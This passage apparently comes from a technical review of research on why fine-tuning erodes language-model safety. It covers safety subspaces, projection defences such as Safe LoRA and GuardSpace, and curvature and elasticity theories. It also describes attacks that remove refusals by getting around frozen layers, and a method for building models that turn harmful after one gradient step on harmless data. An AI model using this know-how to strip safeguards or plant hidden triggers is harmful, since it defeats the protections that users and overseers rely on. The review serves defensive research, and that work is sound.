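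The published tables for this experiment seem to show the effect of keeping directions rather than removing them, because harmfulness and accuracy both rise toward those of the fully fine-tuned model as the fraction grows, and the captions refer to parallel projection. On that reading, the tables still show no selective effect. With half the directions kept, Llama-2 had a harmfulness of 2.15 and an accuracy of 25% whether the directions came from Δ_align or from a random matrix. Qwen2.5-7B was more harmful with the leading directions than with random ones (1.60 against 1.48), with the same 75% accuracy.

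Damage to general ability doesn't explain these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy varied by only about a point across the projections, and the models refused no more than 6% of harmless requests. The pattern also held when the researchers projected one layer at a time, and in a Llama-3.2-1B model that they had aligned with DPO themselves.

### Overlap between updates

The safety subspace could also lie outside the leading directions of Δ_align. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant output directions of three updates: useful training, harmful training and −Δ_align. For each update they took the smallest number of directions that held a chosen share of its squared norm. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions of two updates in d dimensions, then

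overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d. With 200 and 500 directions in 4,096 dimensions, for example, the chance level is 500/4,096, or 12%.

Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, and useful and harmful training overlapped the most. The overlap between harmful training and −Δ_align was never the highest in any layer of any model. The safety-only update, used in place of −Δ_align, overlapped most with useful training. If safety had a subspace of its own, harmful training should have overlapped mainly with the update that taught safety.

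Negating a matrix doesn't change the subspace its singular vectors span, so Δ_align and −Δ_align have exactly the same overlap with any update. Like Djuhera and colleagues' layer score, the overlap measures shared directions and can't show whether an update reverses Δ_align.

It also ignores the input side of each matrix. Take two updates that both write to the first output, one in response to the first input and the other in response to the second:

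[1 0; 0 0] and [0 1; 0 0]

Their overlap is 1 but their cosine is 0, so an overlap above chance is compatible with the near-zero cosines between harmful updates and Δ_align in *AsFT*.

This test could miss a small safety subspace. If harmful training and alignment each had 500 dominant directions in 4,096 dimensions and shared six of them, the number that *LoX* found sufficient to restore refusals in its main model, their overlap would rise only from 12.2% to about 13.1%. Ordinary learning could easily produce a larger rise in another pair.

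The ranking may partly reflect how the updates were produced. Useful and harmful training started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, whereas Δ_align came from the developer's much longer run. That alone could make the useful and harmful updates more alike. The safety-only comparison is fairer because all three updates came from the same researchers' training, and harmful training was not the closest match there either. But useful training had five times as many examples as harmful training, which could also affect the overlap.

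There is strong evidence against treating the leading directions of Δ_align as a safety subspace. These tests cover only dominant directions on the output side, so they are weaker evidence that no linear safety subspace exists.

### Defences that project onto the alignment difference

Some defences built on safety subspaces do preserve refusals. *Safe LoRA* (2024) works on a model after LoRA fine-tuning. It multiplies each layer's update ΔW by C, a matrix derived from Δ_align, and measures the cosine between ΔW and CΔW. If the cosine is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the layer stays unchanged. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the method needs only the base and aligned weights, with no data or further training.

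Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, compared it with plain LoRA on GSM8K, with 10% harmful examples in the data. The table gives each score for the original model, the LoRA model and the model after Safe LoRA:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.8 → 23.8 → 23.6 | 2.4 → 56.0 → 36.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 49.0 → 66.4 → 50.4 | 4.8 → 30.0 → 10.4 |
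| Gemma-2-9B-It | 77.2 → 69.8 → 77.0 | 2.0 → 50.0 → 6.0 |

In Qwen-2 and Gemma-2, Safe LoRA removed most of the harm but also reversed over 90% of the change in accuracy. The reversal helped Gemma-2, because fine-tuning had made it worse at mathematics. In Llama-2, Safe LoRA kept the new accuracy but left most of the harm. A method that switched off the updates to some layers would give the same results without finding any safety direction.

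The form of C could explain this. If C shrinks most directions as strongly as *AsFT*'s approximate projection probably does, then projecting a layer nearly deletes its update.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran the missing control on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing a projection in the style of Safe LoRA with shrinking the update to the same size. The projection restored refusals better than shrinking did against ordinary attacks, so Δ_align carries some information about safety beyond the size of the update. The projection did no better than shrinking against two adaptive attackers who planned for a repair of the weights.

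The exact choice of subspace may matter little. For Qwen-2, Djuhera and colleagues built Safe LoRA's matrix once using the base model and once using a model trained on 500 safety examples, and most of the resulting projections were identical.

### Preserving the outputs for harmful prompts

A newer group of defences finds its subspace from activations. GuardSpace, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the inputs X to each weight matrix. It then restricts the fine-tuning update to the null space of those inputs, using a projection P for which PX = 0. The trained layer computes

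(W + ΔW P) X = WX

so its output for the recorded inputs cannot change.

Suppose harmful prompts give a layer the input (1, 0) and mathematics problems give it (1, 1). Before projection, the training update has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4). The projection sets the first column to zero.

| Input | Change in output without the projection | Change in output with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
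| Mathematics, (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (3, 4) |

The layer can still learn mathematics by using the second input. If the constraint covers every matrix that training changes, each layer passes on the same activations for the recorded prompts, so the whole model responds to them exactly as before.

GuardSpace's P multiplies the update from the right and limits which inputs it can respond to, whereas the P that Ponkshe's group tested multiplies from the left and limits which output directions the update can write to. There is also good reason for harmful updates to lie in the subspace that GuardSpace blocks. The row factor in each token's rank-1 gradient is that token's input activations, so the gradient from a harmful request always responds to that request's activations. The subspace therefore comes close to meeting the first criterion by construction. Whether it meets the second depends on how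 heavily harmless requests use the same activations.

GuardSpace also starts its LoRA adapters from the parts of the weights that matter least for the outputs on harmful prompts. An ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same GSM8K data, separates the two components:

| Starting adapter | Null-space projection | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | 56.0 | 23.8% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2 | 26.2% |
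| Least safety-relevant parts | No | 52.0 | 28.6% |
| Least safety-relevant parts | Yes | 3.6 | 28.0% |

Nearly all of the safety comes from the projection, which causes little or no loss of accuracy. Simple shrinkage would normally weaken the new skill too, as Safe LoRA did in Qwen-2, so GuardSpace is probably more selective than that. With 20% harmful data, GuardSpace's harmful score was 2.4, compared with 60.0 for plain LoRA.

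The ablation doesn't include a random projection of the same rank, which would show how much any restriction helps. Lu and colleagues' rank-1 attacks come close to that control. Each matrix's update could respond to only one random combination of inputs, a much tighter limit than a null-space projection, and the attacks still broke refusals. Restricting an update's inputs is therefore not enough to preserve safety, so the choice of which inputs to block must matter.

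The harmful score also depended on the number of prompts used to build the projection, falling from 24.8 with 120 prompts to between 4 and 6 with more than 220. More prompts cover more kinds of harmful request, but they also leave fewer directions free for training, so this result doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of size. With 520 prompts of ten tokens each, there would be 5,200 activation vectors for a 4,096-dimensional input, which would normally leave no exact null space, so GuardSpace presumably treats very small variances as zero.

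Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, do this openly by setting a threshold. They also argue that limits on weights alone are not enough. To first order, and leaving out the layer's nonlinearity, a layer's output changes by

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

where h₀ is its original input and Δh is the change in that input. A null-space constraint removes the second term for the recorded prompts but leaves the first. The two terms aren't independent, though, since a layer's input for a fixed prompt changes only if training has altered earlier weights. Constraining every trained matrix would remove both. The constraint in this paper covers the output matrix of each feed-forward block, so changes could still enter through other trained matrices. For this reason, the added penalty on activation changes may be useful even though the general argument for it is too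 strong.

Refusals can also survive fine-tuning when no weight subspace is protected. Lu and colleagues penalised changes in the model's final activations on eight harmful questions while leaving the weights free to move in any direction. In the four-task test where Lisa's average harmful score was 52, this method scored 5.7, and task accuracy was as high as after plain fine-tuning. This method and GuardSpace probably both work because they preserve the model's response to harmful prompts, which doesn't require safety to occupy its own directions in the weights. Both also require the developer to control the training run, so they offer no protection once an attacker has the weights.

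### How far a better basis separates safety from learning

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) accept that safety and other learning are mixed in the ordinary weights, and look for coordinates that separate them better. They apply SVD to activations from harmful prompts paired with safe refusals and use the result to rotate each weight matrix. They then freeze the 10% of rotated coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and leave the rest trainable.

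On Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on GSM8K gave these results, with ASR averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Training | Average ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| 10% frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| 10% frozen, rotated coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Freezing sensitive weights in the original coordinates gave 84% of the improvement. The rotation improved safety by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. That small safety gain is uncertain, because also rotating the output side, with rotations that had no information about safety, raised the attack success rate to between 8.2% and 8.4%.

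The comparison also lacks a run in rotated coordinates with nothing frozen. With an Adam-type optimizer, a rotation changes the course of training even without freezing. Freezing only 1% of the rotated coefficients gave an ASR of 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%, so the rotation itself could account for some of the effect.

Kim and colleagues also measured the separation directly on data they had not used to choose the coefficients. In the original coordinates, the frozen part covered 32% of the squared activations on safety examples and 29% on mathematics problems, a ratio of 1.12. In the rotated coordinates, it covered 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. A perfect safety subspace would cover nearly all of the squared activations on safety examples and almost none on mathematics problems. The rotation improves the separation, but protecting safety still restricts much of what the model uses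 for mathematics, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that safety and mathematics separate completely.

Developers can also run this kind of projection during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along gradients for general abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety gradients to the null space of activations from general tasks. Both methods are meant to confine safety updates to directions that interfere little with chosen abilities. If they succeed, developers could create something closer to a safety subspace, even though ordinary alignment doesn't produce one.

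### Attacks that go around a protected region

The weights in a group of layers form a simple kind of weight subspace. Lee and colleagues used such groups to test whether protecting the layers where refusals break also protects the refusals. They attacked six models from four families with 100 harmful examples each, then copied the clean model's activations into the attacked model one layer at a time. Copying from early layers barely helped, but refusals returned abruptly at a certain depth, around layer 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

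They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack. Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before the attack, and the other five models did little better. In Llama, the depth at which clean activations restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The attack had removed refusals by changing the unfrozen weights instead. Freezing still preserved refusals in Llama when the attack used only five or ten harmful examples, so it could help against accidental contamination.

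Lee and colleagues also tried a subspace taken from the attack itself. Deleting the two largest singular directions of short LoRA attacks on the attention matrices restored refusal rates to 76–100% in four models. Deleting two random directions never raised them above 26%, but it also removed less of the update, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of size. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the two largest directions recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attack, but only 35% after eight passes over the data. It did not restore any refusals after an attack that spread its update evenly over the available directions.

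A safety subspace would have to contain the weight changes made by every workable attack, including attacks that appear only after a developer blocks the easy ones. Wei and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights suggested the same problem.

### The same projection in activations and in weights

The clearest contrast between activation space and weight space comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026). Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the words are the same, the difference in activations reflects who the model has been told is speaking. SVD of these differences gave four directions for each of four subjects. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

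Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this persona subspace from its activations at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. In another run, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead, so that the matrices writing to the residual stream could not change along it. This had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the projection.

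One likely reason is that a weight update can move activations along a direction even when the update has no component in that direction. Suppose training alters an early layer only in permitted directions. A later layer receives the altered activations, and its original weights may turn them into movement along the persona subspace. Projecting the activations blocks that movement from any source, whereas projecting the gradients blocks only weight updates that write directly to the subspace. GuardSpace avoids this problem for its recorded prompts because it keeps the inputs to later layers from changing.

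The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the runs with projected activations trained seven kinds of matrix and the runs with projected gradients trained two, although each had its own control. Projecting the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have removed a broader ability to play a bad character. The study covers only one model and measures emergent misalignment, not the loss of refusals.

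Nadaf had slightly more success with a subspace built from the weight updates of three already misaligned models. Blocking changes along its eight directions lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance when prompts were the unit of analysis (p = 0.052). Blocking these directions also impaired a legitimate skill. The model's ability to portray a capable bad character on request fell from 9.3 to 3.5 on a similar scale, while the random constraint left it at 9.6.

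## How curvature can bend harmless training into safety loss

Safety loss is harder to explain after harmless training than after an attack that directly trains the model to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to summarise dialogues or solve school mathematics problems can weaken its refusals, even though the gradient should be almost perpendicular to any small set of directions that matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, released in February 2026, proposes that training can start perpendicular to those directions and curve into them later.

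### The Fisher matrix and the flat case

The paper scores safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of ideal replies, such as refusals of harmful requests. The safety loss of a weight change Δ is the drop in that average. The theory assumes that the aligned model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of replies. No change can then improve the score, so the loss starts at zero with no slope, and for small changes

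safety loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. It is the average of ggᵀ over the model's replies, where g is the gradient of a reply's log-probability with respect to the weights. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in weight space, and their eigenvalues are the curvatures of the safety loss along those directions. A step of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the safety loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5, while the same step along a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.00005.

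In the flat case, F is the same everywhere and fine-tuning moves the weights by a length η in a random direction. The average loss is then

η² · Tr(F) / 2n

where n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. If 1,000 directions out of seven billion have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none, a random step costs on average one seven-millionth as much as an equally long step along a sensitive direction.

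The paper rejects this flat model because harmless data often weaken refusals, sometimes abruptly and more for some tasks than for others. Those facts rule out random updates but not a constant F. If the gradient of a harmless task has even a small component along the sensitive directions, training can damage safety without curvature.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory sets that simpler case aside and asks what happens when the gradient has almost no such component. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights. Let H be the Hessian of that loss, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move. P is the projection onto the d directions in which F has the highest curvature. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

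- The safety loss curves sharply in only a few directions. The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Training starts almost perpendicular to those directions, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The training path bends toward them, with ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ.

F is the curvature of the safety loss, and H is the curvature of the loss on the new task. F^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its curvature in F, so the squared length of F^½Δ is twice the safety loss.

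### From t² drift to t⁴ loss

The derivation uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The weights move at velocity −g, and the time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. As the weights move, the gradient changes, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. Starting from the aligned weights θ*,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³

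The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does. Drift into those directions, weighted by F^½, therefore grows as t², and the safety loss grows as the square of the drift:

drift ≈ ½ γ t²

safety loss ≈ ½ (½ γ t²)² = γ² t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 2⁴, or 16.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let x matter for the new task and y for safety, with both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy and the safety loss is 50y², so the curvature along y is 100. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), and training moves straight along x at first. But the larger x becomes, the more an increase in y lowers the task loss, and the path bends:

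| Time t | Task weight x | Safety weight y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.0201 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.0811 | 0.33 |

Here Hg is (0, 1) and γ is √100 × 1, or 10.

If the initial gradient has a small component in the sensitive directions, that component dominates at first. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the drift of ½γt² − εt, ignoring higher-order terms, and εt is the larger term until t = 2ε/γ. Before then, the loss can grow as t², so doubling the training time multiplies it by only four. The theorem omits a factor of √λ_max that appears in the appendix proof, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. Including it makes the first-order term √λ_max · εt and moves the crossover to 2√λ_max · ε/γ. If the initial gradient in the example had a component of 0.01 along y, the published formula would put the crossover at 0.002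 and the corrected one at 0.02. The corrected value is right, because 0.01t equals ½t² at t = 0.02.

The paper presents the t⁴ law as an explanation for sudden safety failures and argues that curvature takes models out of the safe region faster than a first-order analysis predicts. For small t, however, t⁴ is much smaller than t², so the law describes damage that starts late and then accelerates.

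### Gaps in the proof

The published law also has an extra factor of λ. Under this law, the loss is at least a constant times λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the curvature of F. In the example, γ²t⁴/8 correctly gives 0.02 at t = 0.2, while multiplying by λ = 100 would give 2. The appendix proof ends at γ²t⁴, without λ. The paper's introduction uses an unweighted version of γ, for which λγ² would be correct. The error doesn't change the power of t, but it would distort comparisons between models with different λ.

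A more serious problem is that the formula for the safety loss omits terms of third order in the length of the update, and that length grows in proportion to t. The proof therefore establishes a bound of the form γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³, where C is a constant. For small t, where the law should apply, the second term is larger and the bound is negative.

The missing terms can matter because the safe region may bend too. Change the safety loss in the example from 50y² to 50(y − x²/2)², which is zero along a curve instead of a straight line. At the starting point F and γ are the same as before, and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the training path now bends along with the safe region, and the loss nearly vanishes. The next table gives the safety loss at t = 0.4, with and without a constraint that blocks all movement along y:

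| Safe region | Free training | Movement along y blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, y = 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Curved, y = x²/2 | 0.0005 | 0.32 |

The three-part condition doesn't guarantee a t⁴ loss, because the sensitive directions can rotate during training. The main text describes this rotation as a minor correction, but the rotation term grows as t², like the drift, and can cancel it. An appendix bounds the effect of rotation with a constant ρ and requires γ to exceed ρ, though by the appendix's own inequality γ should exceed 2ρ. Whether harmless training does damage depends on how the path bends relative to the safe region, and the paper doesn't measure the bending of either.

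The right-hand column also qualifies the paper's claim that projection defences give only temporary protection. A fixed projection works unless the safe region curves. Null-space constraints such as GuardSpace's avoid this problem for their recorded prompts because they hold the outputs for those prompts fixed.

The assumption that the aligned model is optimal is also strong. If a little more safety training would improve the model, the safety loss has a slope at θ*, and its change is proportional to t at first. A second appendix gives a weaker assumption, that the loss is at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus a third-order term for every small Δ. This still requires the aligned model to be at a local optimum, because if there were any slope, a small step in the improving direction would make the loss negative.

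Finally, the quadratic formula may become inaccurate before refusals fail. The model discussed earlier opens with a refusal 99% of the time, a logit gap of 4.6. The Fisher information for that gap is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.10 when the gap closes. The true loss at that point, a 50–50 split, is 0.64. Because a confident refusal looks insensitive to small changes, the formula misses most of the loss by the time the behaviour changes.

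### The Fisher spectrum and the overlap score

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* don't test the t⁴ law. A direct test would measure the safety loss at several early steps of harmless training. On a log-log plot, the slope would be about 4 if curvature causes the loss and 2 if first-order overlap does. The paper also doesn't measure ε or γ, and describes the curvature calculation as requiring too much compute. But the condition depends only on the product Hg, which can be approximated from the gradients at two nearby points.

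The first experiment examines the spectrum of F. For each weight matrix, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, randomly projected them down to 4,096 dimensions, and used them to build a Fisher matrix. Its eigenvalues fell sharply after the first few in every type of weight matrix. If each reply contributed one gradient, the rank could not exceed 100, so most of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero for any model. The steep fall within the first 100 is more informative, because random vectors would give nearly equal values. But the experiment has no comparison with ordinary text, and the paper notes that neural networks generally have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. The spectrum is therefore evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but it doesn't show that this structure is specific to safety.

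The second experiment computes an overlap score, uᵀFu, where u is the finished update to a weight matrix after the same random projection. This is the quadratic safety loss without the factor of ½. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
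|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum, dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
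| Pure Bad, harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

An earlier study had selected the fifth row's Alpaca examples by their gradients, to break the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Harmless training often, but not always, made the models in this table more harmful, although the paper states that all fine-tuning did. With LoRA, Llama scored 1.10 after training on SamSum or GSM8K, marginally below its starting value of 1.11.

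Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for the bad advice and the harmful examples than for the three harmless datasets. But it failed to pick out the selected Alpaca examples, which were among the most damaging. Under LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harm, even though Llama's scores ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, which should have made prediction easy. The paper suggests that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, or that capturing its effects requires a second-order score.

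The score has other weaknesses. It grows with the square of the update's length, so a high value may only mean that the model moved farther. Projecting to 4,096 dimensions also adds random errors of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, to each cosine, which would obscure overlaps as small as those in *AsFT*. Because the score uses only the final update, it can't show whether the path curved into the sensitive directions or pointed there from the start, as it may well do when the training data is deliberately bad financial advice.

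### Elasticity

Other explanations of lost alignment do without weight directions and consider only the model's output probabilities. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from the amount of data behind each stage of training. They treat a language model as a compressor, because text with a high probability takes fewer bits to encode. Suppose a model has learned a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and then a little further data arrives. By their theorem, the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁, by a factor of roughly |D₁|/|D₂|. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more:

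|D₁| × change in fit to D₁ = |D₂| × change in fit to D₂

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a change of 0.0001 in the fit to pretraining would accompany a change of 1 in the fit to alignment. Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" for the model's resulting tendency to fall back to its pretrained behavior. In their experiments, this tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

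The theorem applies to a model trained on all the datasets together, with each weighted by its size. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and its loss includes only the new data. A small attack of ten harmful examples would be a negligible share of the combined data, so the theorem doesn't explain why ten examples were enough to remove refusals in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

Ji and colleagues define a return to the earlier model by its behaviour, so elasticity doesn't require the weights to move back along −Δ_align. Both elasticity and the return in activations that Poppi and Lukas found are compatible with updates nearly perpendicular to that direction.

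### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the effect of a single training step on S, the probability that the model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest case, a reply is one token and the model learns each token independently. With learning rate η,

ΔS = η S(1 − S) [ (a − b) · p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ² ]

Here a is the model's distribution over tokens when its reply is aligned, b is its distribution when the reply is not aligned, and p is the distribution in the training data. The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is positive if the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its other replies. The remaining terms form the rebound force, which usually lowers S in a mostly aligned model and raises it in a mostly misaligned one.

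The rebound is stronger when the model's refusals are more alike. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model always refuses with the same token and 0.1 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten. With S at 0.9 and the other replies split evenly between two tokens, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85 in the first case and −0.09 + 0.05 = −0.04 in the second.

The rebound force represents the probability that training takes away from the model's current replies, regardless of where the data move that probability. Despite its name, the force isn't a pull toward the base model, which doesn't appear in the formula. If the training data match the model's own replies, the two forces cancel exactly and S stays the same.

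To test the theory, Huang and colleagues gave base models basic instruction training, then trained them on safe replies and finally on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the models had trained on safe replies. Misaligned models recovered just as readily when trained on good data. In both cases, the second stage trained directly against the first, which alone could explain the results.

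A more specific test used four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles. At matched safety levels, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost safety faster when their refusals had been more uniform. This also happened when the second stage used Alpaca. Huang and colleagues treat Alpaca as nearly neutral, but it rewards compliance, so it probably has a driving force of its own. They did not measure either force directly.

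Their most useful result for the question of reversal comes from models whose safety score had returned to its starting level. If the attack had truly undone the safety training, the safe replies should have become as unlikely as they were at the start. They had not. The table gives the average log-probability per token of those replies in one series of runs on Gemma-2-2B:

| Steps of safety training before the reversal | 0 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
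|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per token | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |

After 1,024 steps and a full loss of the added safety, each token was still about 1.4 times as likely as at the start. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. The unsafe training could explain some of the gap from the zero-step model, because it used the same prompts and that model never received it. But it is harder for this to explain the steady rise with the length of safety training. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this lasting effect.

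### Structure in the harmful-content loss

Bach and colleagues report another trace in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They measured the loss of aligned models on individual examples before and after harmless fine-tuning on Dolly, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of losses:

| Model | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, full | Alpaca, LoRA | Alpaca, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
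| Llama-2-7B | 0.992 | 0.852 | −0.055 | 0.185 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.510 | 0.508 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.067 | 0.129 |

Bach and colleagues also plotted the loss on a grid around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along two gradient-based directions, and compared the curvature patterns before and after training. The patterns differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for Alpaca. In a LoRA run, they differed by 12.79% and 71.98%, respectively. They conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space without erasing it.

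Even though this structure was preserved, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 52.0% of test requests after full fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B to 42.0%. A uniform shift or rescaling of the losses doesn't change their correlation. If losses of 6, 8 and 10 fell to 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would still be 1, even though the harmful text had become far more likely. In one Llama model, the average loss on harmful content fell from 8.54 to 8.09. A loss of 8.54 implies a typical token probability of 0.02%, which is very low for fluent text, so these examples may not represent the replies an attacker would get.

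The repair method, which limits damage to the new task, provides better evidence that safety can still be recovered. It cut harmful replies to 22.5% in Llama-2 and 10.5% in Llama-3.1. If the curvature around harmful content really changes so little, the sensitive directions may also rotate little during harmless training, which would support the t⁴ argument. But a grid in two directions, with 32 examples, is weak evidence about the billions of other directions.

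### Identical behaviour, different gradients

Two models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee that it will stay aligned after even one gradient step. The proof rewrites a network's last layer as two linear layers and rescales them in opposite ways, which changes the gradients but not the outputs.

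Two weights are enough to show how. Let the model be f(x) = w₂w₁x. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), written as (w₁, w₂), both give f(x) = x. Now take one gradient step on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, for an example with input 1 and target 2:

| Starting weights | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.02 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | (100.0001, 1.01) | 101 |

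When the weights are matrices rather than single numbers, Bakman and colleagues can choose the rescaling so that one training step on harmless data makes the model produce a particular forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs they can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to the width of the hidden layer.

They also trained language models to refuse at their current weights but comply after a step on 32 Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of safe replies to AdvBench requests for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

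| Data for the single step | Original model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No step | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The original model barely changed. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training, and their theorem covers only tests of outputs. An evaluator who can examine the weights, or fine-tune a copy and test it again, could still tell the two models apart.
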